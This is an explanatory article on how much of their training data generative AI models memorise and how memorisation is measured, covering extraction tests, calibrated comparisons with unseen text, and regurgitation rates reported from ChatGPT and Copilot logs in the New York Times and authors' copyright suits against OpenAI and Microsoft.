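# How much of their training data AI models memorise, and whether it happens outside the laboratory

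## What does it mean for a model to memorise, and what is in dispute?

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or computer code after training on large collections of such material. Most of what they produce is new, but occasionally a model reproduces a passage or picture from its training data, exactly or almost exactly, because training has left that item encoded in the model. Researchers call this memorisation. They first studied it as a privacy problem, since anyone able to query a model trained on hospital records might recover a patient's details. It has since become a copyright problem too, and there is a long-running dispute about how common it is.

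The dispute became widely known on 27 December 2023, when the *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on memorisation for lawyers, reprints some of the newspaper's evidence, including a long output from OpenAI's GPT-4 model beside a *Times* investigation of New York's taxi trade. The output matches the article for hundreds of words, with small differences such as "yellow cabs" for "signature yellow cabs". OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model into producing such outputs.

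### How a passage gets into the weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards.

During training, a program runs a text through the model, compares the prediction at each position with the token that follows, and shifts the weights a little to make that token more probable. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". After "There are few", the program raises the probability of "people", and it does the same for every later token in the passage. Other texts shift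 the weights towards different continuations, such as a Lemony Snicket novel in which "There are few" is followed by "sights sadder than a ruined book".

Across many texts, most of these pulls blend into general patterns of English. But if one passage appears repeatedly, its pulls add up, and the weights can end up favouring its exact wording. Developers want the model to learn general patterns, but training optimises only for better prediction of the next token, and memorising a passage verbatim is one way to achieve that.

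Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is a short example of the effect. It is grammatical but meaningless, so knowing English gives little reason to expect any of its words. Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 on it, in a test the U.S. Copyright Office cites. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each of the remaining words more than 90%. Given the first word, the model therefore had a better than one in seven chance of producing the rest of the sentence. Linguists often quote the sentence, so the training data presumably held many copies.

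The same multiplication works for any passage. Researchers usually split a training passage into a prefix, the opening that they give to the model, and a suffix, the true continuation. The probability that the model generates the suffix is

P(suffix | prefix) = p(token 1 | prefix) × p(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × p(token k | everything before it)

Small differences in the probability of each token make a large difference to the probability of a whole suffix. If the typical probability is 99% per token, a model has about a 60% chance of producing a fifty-token suffix in full. At 90% per token the chance falls to about half of one per cent, and at 50% it is roughly one in a quadrillion.

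The text a user sees also depends on the decoding procedure, the rule that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the text varies from run to run even though the weights don't change. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) give the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (Meta has published its weights for anyone to download). At each step one token is far more probable than the rest, and greedy decoding returns the opening of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Many English sentences could start with a couple's name, so the high probabilities of these particular tokens come from that book.

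### Three words for three things

Memorisation is the encoding of a specific training example in a model's weights, so that the model gives it an unusually high probability. This is a technical term and does not imply human-like recall. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorised a specific piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Extraction is getting a model to output a memorised example by deliberate prompting. Regurgitation is output that reproduces training data word for word or nearly so, whatever the user intended. A successful extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, but regurgitation can happen without extraction, as when a student asks for help with an essay and unknowingly receives a paragraph of somebody's article.

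Resemblance alone does not count as memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann show a generated picture of Darth Vader after a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognisable, and a film studio might well object on legal grounds, but the training data contained no such picture.

Memorisation happens during training. Extraction and regurgitation happen later, when somebody uses the model, if at all. Lemley and Cooper report that a short snippet from the start of the first *Harry Potter* book is enough to make Llama 3.1 70B generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. If a company put that model behind a chatbot that checked every reply against a database of novels and blocked any match, customers would never see the book. But the model's weights would be unchanged, and anyone who removed the filter could still extract the novel.

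Training on a book also does not guarantee that a model memorises it. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data too, but when Lemley and Cooper ran the same procedure on it with prompts of several lengths, they got a pastiche in the novel's voice and no near-verbatim text. The pastiche named the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned, so training had left some trace of the book. A failed extraction is weaker evidence than a successful one, since another prompt or a better method might have worked. Lemley and Cooper concede that this makes it hard to say with confidence that a model has not memorised a particular text.

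### Four amounts under one name

"How much is memorised?" has at least four answers, each a different kind of number.

- The share of training passages. Researchers sample passages from the training data, give the model each prefix, and count how often the true suffix comes back. Meta cited such a figure to the Copyright Office, about 1% for one model. Published estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, and Lemley and Cooper warn that each belongs to a particular model, dataset and extraction method.
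- The share of one work. This is the proportion of a single book, article or song that a given model can reproduce. For Llama 3.1 70B it is nearly everything in the first *Harry Potter* and, so far as anyone has found, nothing in *Sandman Slim*.
- The share of users' outputs. Here the count runs over what people actually receive from a chatbot, so it depends on what they ask for and on the developer's filters as much as on the weights. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations that a court ordered OpenAI to make available to the *Times* are evidence of this kind.
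- The bits stored in the weights. A model's capacity is the total amount of information about its training data that it can store. One much-quoted estimate, 3.6 bits per parameter (that is, per weight), comes from small models trained under special conditions.

One of these numbers can be high while another is low. A novel of a hundred thousand tokens makes up one part in a hundred million of a training set of ten trillion. If a model memorised every word of it, the share of training passages memorised would barely change, though to the novelist the amount would be large. The novel also wouldn't appear in users' outputs if nobody asked for it. Even a small percentage of a huge collection can be a lot of text. The U.S. Copyright Office responded to Meta's 1% figure by pointing out that the dataset in question, a public collection called the Pile, includes over 200 million documents.

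### The positions

The dispute began with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In a 2021 study, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about 600 distinct training examples from it without giving it any meaningful input, so the text could only have come from the weights.

Companies have since taken different positions. Google took the more absolute one in 2023, telling the Copyright Office that there is "no copy of the training data" in the model itself, in any format. OpenAI told the same inquiry that weights are just "large strings of numbers" reflecting statistical relationships between tokens. One argument for this view is that the training data is too large to fit in the weights, however it is compressed. The advocacy group Public Knowledge noted that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, fill about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of the image collection it was trained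 on fills some 80,000.

That is true, and it rules out the idea that a model is an archive of everything it trained on. But it limits only the total a model can store, not how that capacity is divided among training examples. A model could keep only faint shared traces of thousands of images, yet store one almost intact because it was repeated often enough. The numbers in a model are statistical, but so are the numbers behind "Colorless green ideas". Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that patterns and correlations can describe anything perfectly if they are detailed enough. The Copyright Office agreed with them, concluding that when a model outputs a near-identical copy of a training example that the prompt did not supply, the example must exist in some form in the weights.

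OpenAI's better-known position is more modest. In a post of 8 January 2024 answering the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) called regurgitation "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero" and memorisation "a rare failure of the learning process". It accepted that memorisation is more common for repeated content, and said that the *Times* passages appeared to come from old articles that many other websites had copied. It also accused the newspaper of manipulating its prompts, often by pasting in long excerpts, and perhaps of picking the best results from many attempts. The company has not changed its position since. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a page OpenAI was still updating in late 2026, repeats the accusation of "forced regurgitation".

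That post calls both regurgitation and memorisation "rare", but these are different claims. The first is about the share of users' outputs that contain regurgitated text, which OpenAI is better placed than anyone to know, though neither statement gives a figure. Memorisation concerns what training leaves in the weights, and the outputs of well-behaved users can't establish that, however many users there are.

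A stronger version of the case makes memorisation depend on the prompt by definition. *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), written for the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, treats memorisation as an event in which a model outputs training text, "typically under targeted or adversarial prompting". Stout finds such events uncommon and concentrated in repetitive or predictable material, such as licence texts and contact lines. Focusing on outputs is reasonable for Stout's subject, privacy law, which mostly attaches liability to disclosure. But the definition also guarantees part of the conclusion, because any output depends on who prompts the model and how.

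Stout misreads the GPT-2 study, which is one of his main pieces of evidence, by dividing 604 confirmed extractions by more than 600,000 generated texts to get a memorisation rate of about 0.1%. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, explains that the team checked only 1,800 of those texts, searching for each on the internet by hand, and found that about 600 were memorised. Stout's rate is therefore correct only if none of the unchecked texts were memorised. The one-in-three rate among the checked texts isn't a general rate either, because the team had ranked the outputs to find likely cases. The 600 is a lower bound, and Carlini asks lawyers on both sides to conclude from this line of work only that models sometimes emit training data.

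Days after the *Times* sued, the economist Tyler Cowen expressed scepticism about the role of prompting. He argued that if you measure a toothpick finely enough, convert its length into binary and translate the result into English, you can find that day's front page in it, which would be grounds to sue the toothpick company. His point was that a user who tries hard enough can make anything appear to contain any text.

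To answer Cowen, we need to ask how much of the text the user supplied. Someone who reads the front page off a toothpick must already know the page to choose the measurement. Lemley and Cooper say much the same of Microsoft Word, which "contains" *Hamlet* only in the sense that you can type it. By contrast, when a few lines bring back 304 pages, the user plainly did not supply the rest. The *Times* prompts, which ran from a sentence to several paragraphs, fall in between. A longer prefix makes a memorised passage easier to recover, so OpenAI has a fair point if the question is what ordinary readers of ChatGPT receive, but even a long prefix does not include the text that follows it.

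Cooper and Grimmelmann's core reply to the adversarial-user defence is that regurgitation "is a symptom of memorization in the model, not its cause." The capacity to produce the text is latent in the weights from the end of training, and the model may with some probability produce it for any user, with or without bad intent. Filters can stop the text from reaching people, but changing what the model has memorised requires changing the model itself. This argument doesn't establish how much a model has memorised, and memorisation could still be rare. But rare regurgitation doesn't prove that the weights contain no memorised text.

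Adi Haviv and colleagues argued the other side again in February 2026. According to Lemley and Cooper's summary, they compare extraction to reconstructing pictures from brain scans, where the signal may carry information about an image but a recognisable image appears only after a separate step has inferred one. On this view, extraction depends too heavily on the prompt and on prior knowledge to show what the weights hold. The comparison seems weak at the decisive point, because reconstructing a picture from a brain scan requires a second system with its own information about what pictures look like, whereas in extraction the model under test generates the words itself.

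### The one-in-a-thousand passage

So far the evidence has mostly favoured the people who say the text is in the model. The cases between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* are harder for everyone. Lemley, who has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright suits, and Cooper consider a passage that a model generates once in a thousand tries at the same prompt.

It seems more natural to say that the model composes all thousand outputs on the spot, and that the passage matching a book is no more stored than the rest, which is close to the developers' picture. All thousand come out of the same weights by the same process, so if that passage is stored, one might think the other 999 are too, along with every other text the model could produce. A model that fits in one data centre would then hold more texts than the observable universe has atoms, which is absurd.

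But a passage that appears once in a thousand outputs can be far more likely than any of the other 999, each of which might have a probability of one in a hundred million. If the prompt is run another thousand times, the memorised passage will probably appear again, among 999 new texts. Chance does not explain this. When the same test is run on similar text the model never saw, the probabilities that Lemley and Cooper cite are at most about one in ten million billion. For a suffix of fifty tokens, a probability of one in a thousand also requires the model to give each token a high probability, typically 87%.

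Lemley and Cooper accept that such a passage is memorised in the technical sense, but doubt that the model legally contains a copy of it. They compare what the weights hold to ingredients that produce the text only when combined in just the right way. Their conclusion is tentative, all the more so because, as they note, a passage with a probability of one in a thousand may still be by far the most probable continuation. Beam search, a decoding procedure that tracks several candidate continuations and keeps the most likely, will then often return the passage on the first attempt and on every later one. The passage may therefore take a thousand attempts or only one, depending on which decoding procedure the tester chooses.

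## What share of a training set can be shown to be memorised?

Depending on the decoding procedure, a model may produce a passage on the first attempt or only on the thousandth. This makes it hard to count memorised passages, because each passage has to be classed as either memorised or not. Most published figures rely on a single simple test to make that classification.

### The prefix-suffix test

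Researchers draw a random sample of passages, usually 100 tokens long, from a model's training data. They prompt the model with only the first 50 tokens of each passage and have it generate the next 50 by greedy decoding. They count a passage as extracted only if all 50 generated tokens match the original. The proportion of sampled passages extracted is the estimate for the whole dataset.

Fifty tokens is about 37 English words, or a couple of sentences. These lengths are a convention. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that Carlini's team has tried prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens, while the developers of Pythia, a family of open-weight research models, used 32 tokens for both the prefix and the continuation. The test also requires the training text, so outsiders can run it only on models whose training data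 is public or partly known. For other models, they depend on the developers to report results, as Google and Meta have done by publishing extraction rates in their reports on new models.

### One attempt or many

Greedy decoding makes the test repeatable and means it takes little compute, but it hides large differences in how likely passages are to appear when a user samples from the model. If the model gives every token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.98, the whole suffix appears in a sample with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%, and ten samples give about a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. At 0.9 per token, those chances fall to about 0.5% and 5%. Greedy decoding returns the full suffix in both cases, because the true token is the most probable one at every step, so the test counts both passages as memorised. It would also count a passage at 0.51 per token, where sampling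 would produce the suffix about once in 400 trillion attempts.

Greedy decoding can also miss passages that sampling finds easily. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a training passage tested on Pythia 12B, which has 12 billion weights. The model ranked the correct token first at each of the first 36 positions in the suffix, but second at the next. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token there and its output diverged from the passage, so the test recorded a failure. But the correct token was still fairly likely at that position, and it ranked first at every later position, given the correct text up to that point. With sampling, the model produces the exact suffix 16.2% of the time, or about once in six attempts.

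Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes or no with the probability itself, a method they call probabilistic extraction. There is no need to sample thousands of outputs. The tester feeds the model the entire true passage, reads off the probability it gives to each true token along the way, and multiplies the probabilities of the suffix tokens together. If the result is p, the chance of seeing the suffix at least once in n independent attempts is

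P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula can also be rearranged to give the number of attempts needed for any level of confidence. To be 95% sure of seeing the suffix, a user needs seven attempts in the 0.98 example and about 580 in the 0.9 example. The team checked the shortcut by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with the formula.

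They then measured 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection of one company's correspondence that forms part of the Pile. Greedy decoding recovered 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. Under sampling with no limit on the number of attempts, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. (The sampling rule, known as top-k, allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so many suffixes could never appear at all.)

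Sampling extracts more memorised text than greedy decoding when attempts are unlimited, but less when a user tries only a few times. If we count only the suffixes with at least an even chance of appearing, Pythia 2.8B needs about 17 attempts per prompt before sampling matches the greedy rate. If we require near certainty within ten attempts, almost no suffixes qualify. The standard greedy test can therefore understate how much the model has memorised and overstate how much a typical user will see, so both sides of the dispute can cite this experiment.

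The choice of method can reverse the ranking of two models. Pythia 1B leaks more of the Enron emails on the greedy test than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data. But GPT-Neo leaks more when leakage is measured by probability, however many attempts the tester allows.

### Why the estimates run from 0.1% to 10%

Lemley and Cooper put the share of training sequences memorised at 0.1% to 10%, but the upper end of that range needs care. Among the works they cite for it is a 2023 study by Milad Nasr and colleagues, and they quote its statement that memorised text takes up about 10% of a model's *capacity*, which is a different quantity from the share of training passages memorised.

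Much of the spread comes from the tester's choices, and the effect of suffix length is probably the easiest to see. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) varied only the suffix length. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open-weight model with public training data, and prompted the model with a 50-token prefix from each. With greedy decoding, the model got the next token right for 65% of the passages, the next ten right for 7.54%, and the next fifty right for 0.74%. A tester could report either of the last two numbers as "the extraction rate" for the same model and passages.

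The measured share also depends on the prompt, because longer prefixes make memorised passages easier to recover. A study that uses short prefixes will find less memorisation in the same model.

The measured rate also depends on the corpus, because some kinds of text appear many times on the internet with hardly a word changed. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers gave a partly trained one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model the openings of documents it had already trained on, and found many that it completed word for word. Software licences and other boilerplate were especially common. A sample with plenty of such text will give a higher rate than a sample of prose that has rarely been copied. Hayes and colleagues warn that their Enron rates may not hold for the rest of the Pile. The same caution applies to citing the figure of about 1% for GPT-J, another model trained on the Pile, as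 a general fact about language models.

### When a match is only a good guess

The 65% at a suffix length of one token is not a rate of memorisation, because a competent model can often guess the next word. OLMo 2 guessed the next token correctly 58% of the time on Wikipedia passages from after its training ended. It is harder to decide at what suffix length, or at what probability, guessing stops being a good explanation.

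Output that matches a training passage doesn't by itself prove that the model memorised it, because a chatbot can copy text from its prompt. Cooper and colleagues asked the chatbot version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen. It copied 70.1% of the training passages exactly, and 70.6% of the new ones.

The same fault can appear in serious methods. In 2024 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorised if a computer search can find a prompt that is shorter than the text and makes the model produce it. Cooper's team tried this on Llama 2 13B, with a slightly relaxed criterion for success. The search found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But it also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player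 Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. That prompt contained several words of the remark itself, which probably helped. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this search can't show that it did.

Researchers can address this by running the same test on similar text that the model never saw and looking for training passages that stand out from the unseen text. Hayes and colleagues had already made an informal comparison between the Enron emails and emails from a spam-filtering dataset. They counted an email as recovered if it had at least a 90% chance of appearing at least once in a given number of attempts. Even with 500,000 attempts, they recovered only 0.3% of the unseen emails, against 4.4% of the training emails. This is reassuring, but spam and office correspondence are a loose match, and the check included no rule for deciding whether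 any one passage was memorised.

Cooper and colleagues supply such a rule with a conformal test, a standard statistical method based on ranks. They match the 5,000 training passages, from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, with 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. For every passage, they compute the probability that the model generates the true suffix. They choose in advance how often they are willing to call an unseen passage memorised (the false-positive rate). If they choose 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest probability among the controls, and they count a training passage as memorised only if its probability is above that.

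To see why this works, imagine one more unseen passage, drawn in the same way as the controls. Nothing distinguishes it from them, so it is equally likely to land in any of the 5,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top five is 5 in 5,001, or just under 0.1%. In general, for a candidate passage and N controls, the test computes

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

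and the researchers claim memorisation when this value is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate. The argument needs no assumption about how the probabilities are distributed. It does mean that 5,000 controls can't support a rate below 1 in 5,001, and that a stricter claim needs more controls.

With greedy decoding, there is no threshold to choose, because each suffix either matches or doesn't. OLMo 2 32B reproduced the ten-token suffixes of 7.54% of the training passages. Its false-positive rate, measured on control passages it can't have memorised, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extraction can therefore be explained without memorisation, but the comparison doesn't show which matches those are.

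The exact-match rate for fifty-token suffixes, the standard length, was 0.74%, compared with 0.04% for the control passages. A single control passage accounted for that 0.04%, and it turned out to contain text from before the training cutoff. Hardly any of the exact matches at this length therefore look like lucky guesses.

The over-counting argument applies to a good deal of published work. Cooper and colleagues cite *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), in which Xinyue Liu and others studied copyrighted books, as one example. Its main measure counts any matching run of five or more words. The prompts were detailed plot summaries, which could supply some of those words, and Liu and colleagues ran no comparison on unseen books. They did remove five-word runs that an output shared with its prompt, but a model could still assemble a match from words scattered through the prompt. A total built from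 five-word matches therefore contains an unknown amount of guessing, though this does not show that the books are absent from the models.

### How much survives the comparison

Cooper and colleagues ran a fairer test, using probabilities instead of greedy matches and allowing a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. They had to set the threshold for ten-token suffixes at 0.95, because the model gave some unseen ones a probability close to 1. For fifty-token suffixes, the threshold was 0.0000089. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they could count 1.06% of training passages as memorised using ten-token suffixes and 2.64% using fifty-token suffixes. Longer suffixes yield fewer exact matches but more detectable memorisation, because unseen text almost never scores well over that length.

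It is hard to keep training text out of the controls, because new Wikipedia entries reuse old text. A detailed search found earlier material in 12 of the 5,000 control passages. These 12 were in effect training data, and ten of them ranked at the very top, which raised the threshold. Such contamination makes the test too cautious. At the strictest setting the sample allowed, the measured rate was 0.44% with the 12 passages included and 3.06% without them.

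At looser settings, the excess over the controls rises to about 9 percentage points with a false-positive rate of 1%, and to about 18 with a rate of 10%, which is well above the top of the usual range. The 18-point figure is less reliable because it depends much more heavily on how well the controls match the training passages. Control entries from 2024 will often describe people and events absent from the model's training data, so their wording may be harder to predict even if the model has memorised no wording from the older entries. This matters less at the strict setting, where a training passage has to beat all but a handful of 5,000 controls. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching is always a best effort. They also prefer strict settings because researchers in this field generally regard a false claim of memorisation as worse than a missed one.

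### Memorised text that nobody could sample

For a single book there is no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues use a simpler comparison. They pair a book from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author, published after the training cutoff, such as *The Hunger Games* with Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025). They score every overlapping fifty-token suffix in both books. Before setting a threshold, they remove passages that the newer book quotes from elsewhere, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had surely seen. The threshold for the older book is the highest score in the rest of the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

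The thresholds for four pairs of books ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21. Such small probabilities can still be evidence of memorisation because each is the product of fifty token probabilities. A probability of 10^-27 over fifty tokens corresponds to a geometric mean of about 29% per token. Single tokens in ordinary prose often reach 29%, but the unseen novel never averaged that much over fifty tokens in a row.

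A passage just above such a threshold will never turn up in practice. At a probability of 10^-21, a user would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if it clears the threshold and a user could almost certainly generate it within a realistic number of attempts. For example, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* clears its threshold, but only 12.3% would appear within 100,000 attempts.

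This evidence is weaker than the Wikipedia result in one respect. The threshold is the highest score in one particular book and has no false-positive rate, so another novel by the same author might contain a more predictable passage that would raise it. Cooper and colleagues partly address this by also applying the highest of the four thresholds to every book. It is also reassuring that the method can find almost no memorisation in a book from the training data, as with Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, where only one suffix cleared the threshold.

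### Completing text that was never there

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to this line of work. According to their poster, the researchers took passages that a model could complete word for word, filtered them out of the training data, trained a new model from scratch on the rest, and gave it the same prefixes. The new model still completed some of the passages, so a word-for-word completion does not prove that a text was in the training data.

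Liu and colleagues also tried a much stricter filter, based on matches as short as five tokens between a passage and the training data. Even then, the model could complete some texts, including a heading, "HISTORY CRIME AND PUNISHMENT", repeated many times; a run of December dates with their weekdays; the letters of the alphabet separated by dashes; and a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office.

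Liu and colleagues conclude that a common definition of when a text is in a dataset is inadequate. Under this definition, a text is in a dataset if it shares a sufficiently long run of tokens with something there, which ignores other information available during training. They also show that people can game the definition. A developer could truthfully report that a text is not in a dataset by this definition, and still use the dataset to train a model that completes the text.

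Cooper and colleagues reply that Liu's team did not remove near-duplicates. If a licence or a clause of the U.S. Constitution appears in thousands of places, with small differences in punctuation or layout, deleting the exact copies leaves many others to learn from. A model that completes the passage has still memorised it from the remaining copies. They add that completions that succeed because the text is predictable do not invalidate a calibrated test. If a model can continue any alphabet or repeated heading, it will also continue the unseen ones among the controls, which will raise the threshold, so nobody will claim memorisation.

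The point about near-duplicates seems right for the experiments that removed only exact copies. It is less convincing for the five-token filter, since two texts that share no run of five tokens are hardly near-duplicates. But most of the listed examples that survive that filter are patterns, and the point about predictability applies to them. The list of presidents is a harder case. A model could assemble it from facts learned in many separate places, and it isn't obvious what a tester could use as a matched control, since there is no second list of equally famous people that the model has never seen.

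Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, is an author of both papers, and they conflict less than they first appear to. Liu's team shows that a model's completing a passage doesn't establish that a particular document was in the training data. This matters to a publisher trying to prove that a company copied its website when the same text was also on fifty others. Cooper's team asks whether the model's weights encode the wording, wherever it came from. The deletion experiments give little reason to doubt that the weights encode a passage that is long and distinctive and that no control comes close to matching.

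### What a failed extraction leaves open

Calibration doesn't make a failed extraction better evidence that the model hasn't memorised a passage. The conformal test limits how often researchers wrongly claim memorisation, but not how often they miss it. They make no claim either way about passages below the threshold, so the 2.64% for Wikipedia is a minimum. Similarly, if a developer reports that 99% of passages failed the greedy test, this shows only that the model has memorised at least about 1%.

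A memorised passage can fail the test because the prompt is unsuitable, because greedy decoding picks a wrong token, or because the test requires an exact match. The exact-match requirement is perhaps the hardest to defend, because a copy with one changed comma is still a copy by any ordinary standard. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, a 50-token suffix has a probability of exactly zero if one of its tokens is not among the model's 40 most likely, even if the model gives each of the other 49 a probability close to 1.

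In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much memorisation is missed when only exact copies are counted. In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-weight version of the first Llama model produced the exact suffix with a probability of 14%. Including two slightly different versions raised the probability to about 36%. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable variants is impossible in practice, because a fifty-token suffix has more than a trillion variants even if only two tokens can change. Estimating the total by sampling can take around 100,000 outputs for each passage.

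Their solution is a form of beam search that follows the 20 most probable continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of those that end close enough to the true text. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For some passages, the measured probability was zero for an exact match but more than 0.85 for a near match. The team counted every passage with a probability of at least one in a thousand. By that measure, OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42% of a sample of Wikipedia passages exactly, and 2.57% exactly or nearly so. Even the higher figure is a minimum, because the search adds up only the variants it finds.

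## How often does memorised text appear in ordinary use?

All of these tests start from a passage the tester already has, but most people ask chatbots for things like recipes, cover letters or help with code. Finding out how often they receive memorised text requires searching records of real conversations, which normally only the company that runs the chatbot can do.

Lawsuits have given experts access to some of these records. A federal court in New York is handling the *New York Times* suit together with several others against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include five groups of news publishers, with 19 outlets in total, and thirteen authors, among them John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin. The court made OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed, and experts on both sides searched them for the plaintiffs' works.

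### The searches

In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and reported the results of the searches. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which covers the news cases, says OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim passages from the publishers' articles, a rate of 0.00012%, or about one in 830,000 conversations. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, and the longest passages anyone identified were 29 and 43 words long.

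In its brief on the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) reports 14 verbatim or nearly verbatim passages from the 212 books at issue. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. OpenAI adds that none amounted to more than 0.017% of a book, which looks like a mistake. For a 122-word passage to be that small a share, the book would need more than 700,000 words. In an ordinary novel of 80,000 words, the passage would be about 0.15%, which is still tiny.

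The authors searched a larger set of 108 million ChatGPT conversations and found 31 cases. This count deserves more attention than OpenAI gives it, because of where the extra conversations probably came from. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation of protected books and articles. Adding those to the original 20 million gives exactly 108 million. If the authors did search both sets, then even if all 31 cases came from the unfiltered conversations, the rate there was only about one in 2.8 million. So the filter is unlikely to be the main reason why long passages from these books are rare in the logs. (The older conversations were not a random sample, though, and other safeguards may already have been at work.)

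Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, also runs on OpenAI's models. Microsoft (2026) cites a search of 8.2 million Copilot conversations by the authors' expert, Shawn Shan, who found 24 responses with at least 30 words matching one of the books. He found no matches for 202 of the 212 books.

| Search | Conversations | Cases | Rate per conversation | One case in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles in ChatGPT, OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% | 830,000 |
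| Books in ChatGPT, OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% | 1.4 million |
| Books in ChatGPT, the authors | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |
| Books in Copilot, the authors' expert | 8.2 million | 24 | 0.00029% | 340,000 |

The Copilot rate is about ten times the rate for the same books in ChatGPT. Differences in the search method or in what people use the two products for could explain this. Web search could also explain it, because a chatbot can quote a page it has just looked up without having memorised it.

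Most conversations in any such sample have nothing to do with the plaintiffs' works, so the logs reveal little about people who do ask about them. OpenAI's expert ran a separate study on this point. He chose 710 of the publishers' works at random, submitted prompts about them, and collected more than 68,000 outputs, or nearly a hundred for each work. None of the outputs regurgitated any of the text. (Experts on both sides did get some text out when they set out to force it.)

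This is good evidence that a typical article from these publishers doesn't come out when someone asks about it, but weaker evidence about exceptions. Even when a random sample of 710 works contains no case, up to 0.4% of all the works could still produce one, at the usual 95% confidence level. The publishers assert 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), so that share would be about 45,000 articles. We should also expect some exceptions, because memorisation is more common for text that many websites have copied, and a small random sample will mostly contain articles that few websites have copied.

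### From conversations to outputs

OpenAI describes the books search as covering 95 million outputs and then gives the rate as 0.00007%. That percentage is not a share of outputs. A conversation in the sample contains nearly five outputs on average, so the same 14 cases give two different rates:

14 / 20,000,000 conversations = 0.00007%

14 / 95,000,000 outputs = 0.000015%

Both rates are correct, but only the second can be multiplied by a number of outputs. A chatbot that produced a billion outputs a day and regurgitated these books at that rate would give users about 150 passages from them a day, or about 54,000 a year. Using the rate for conversations by mistake would give a figure of 700 a day.

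Fourteen cases is a small sample, consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 80 to 250 per billion outputs. The 24 news passages come from the same 20 million conversations, so they would add roughly 250 cases a day.

OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models, so a billion outputs a day is plausible. At that scale, one side can stress that any one user is very unlikely to receive a passage from these books, and the other that some user probably receives one every few minutes. Most of the passages would be about as long as a quotation in a book review, which matters if the concern is that people will read the chatbot's output instead of buying the book.

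The range that OpenAI quotes for the publishers' experts seems to mix units in the same way. The lowest rate, 0.000002%, comes from the search for articles from *The Intercept*, a fairly small news site. In 20 million conversations, that rate would amount to 0.4 of a conversation, so the expert must have divided by a larger number. In 95 million outputs, it would amount to about two cases. The publishers' figures therefore can't safely be ranked against one another, or against the 0.00012% from OpenAI's expert, without knowing what each expert divided by.

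### What the counts leave out

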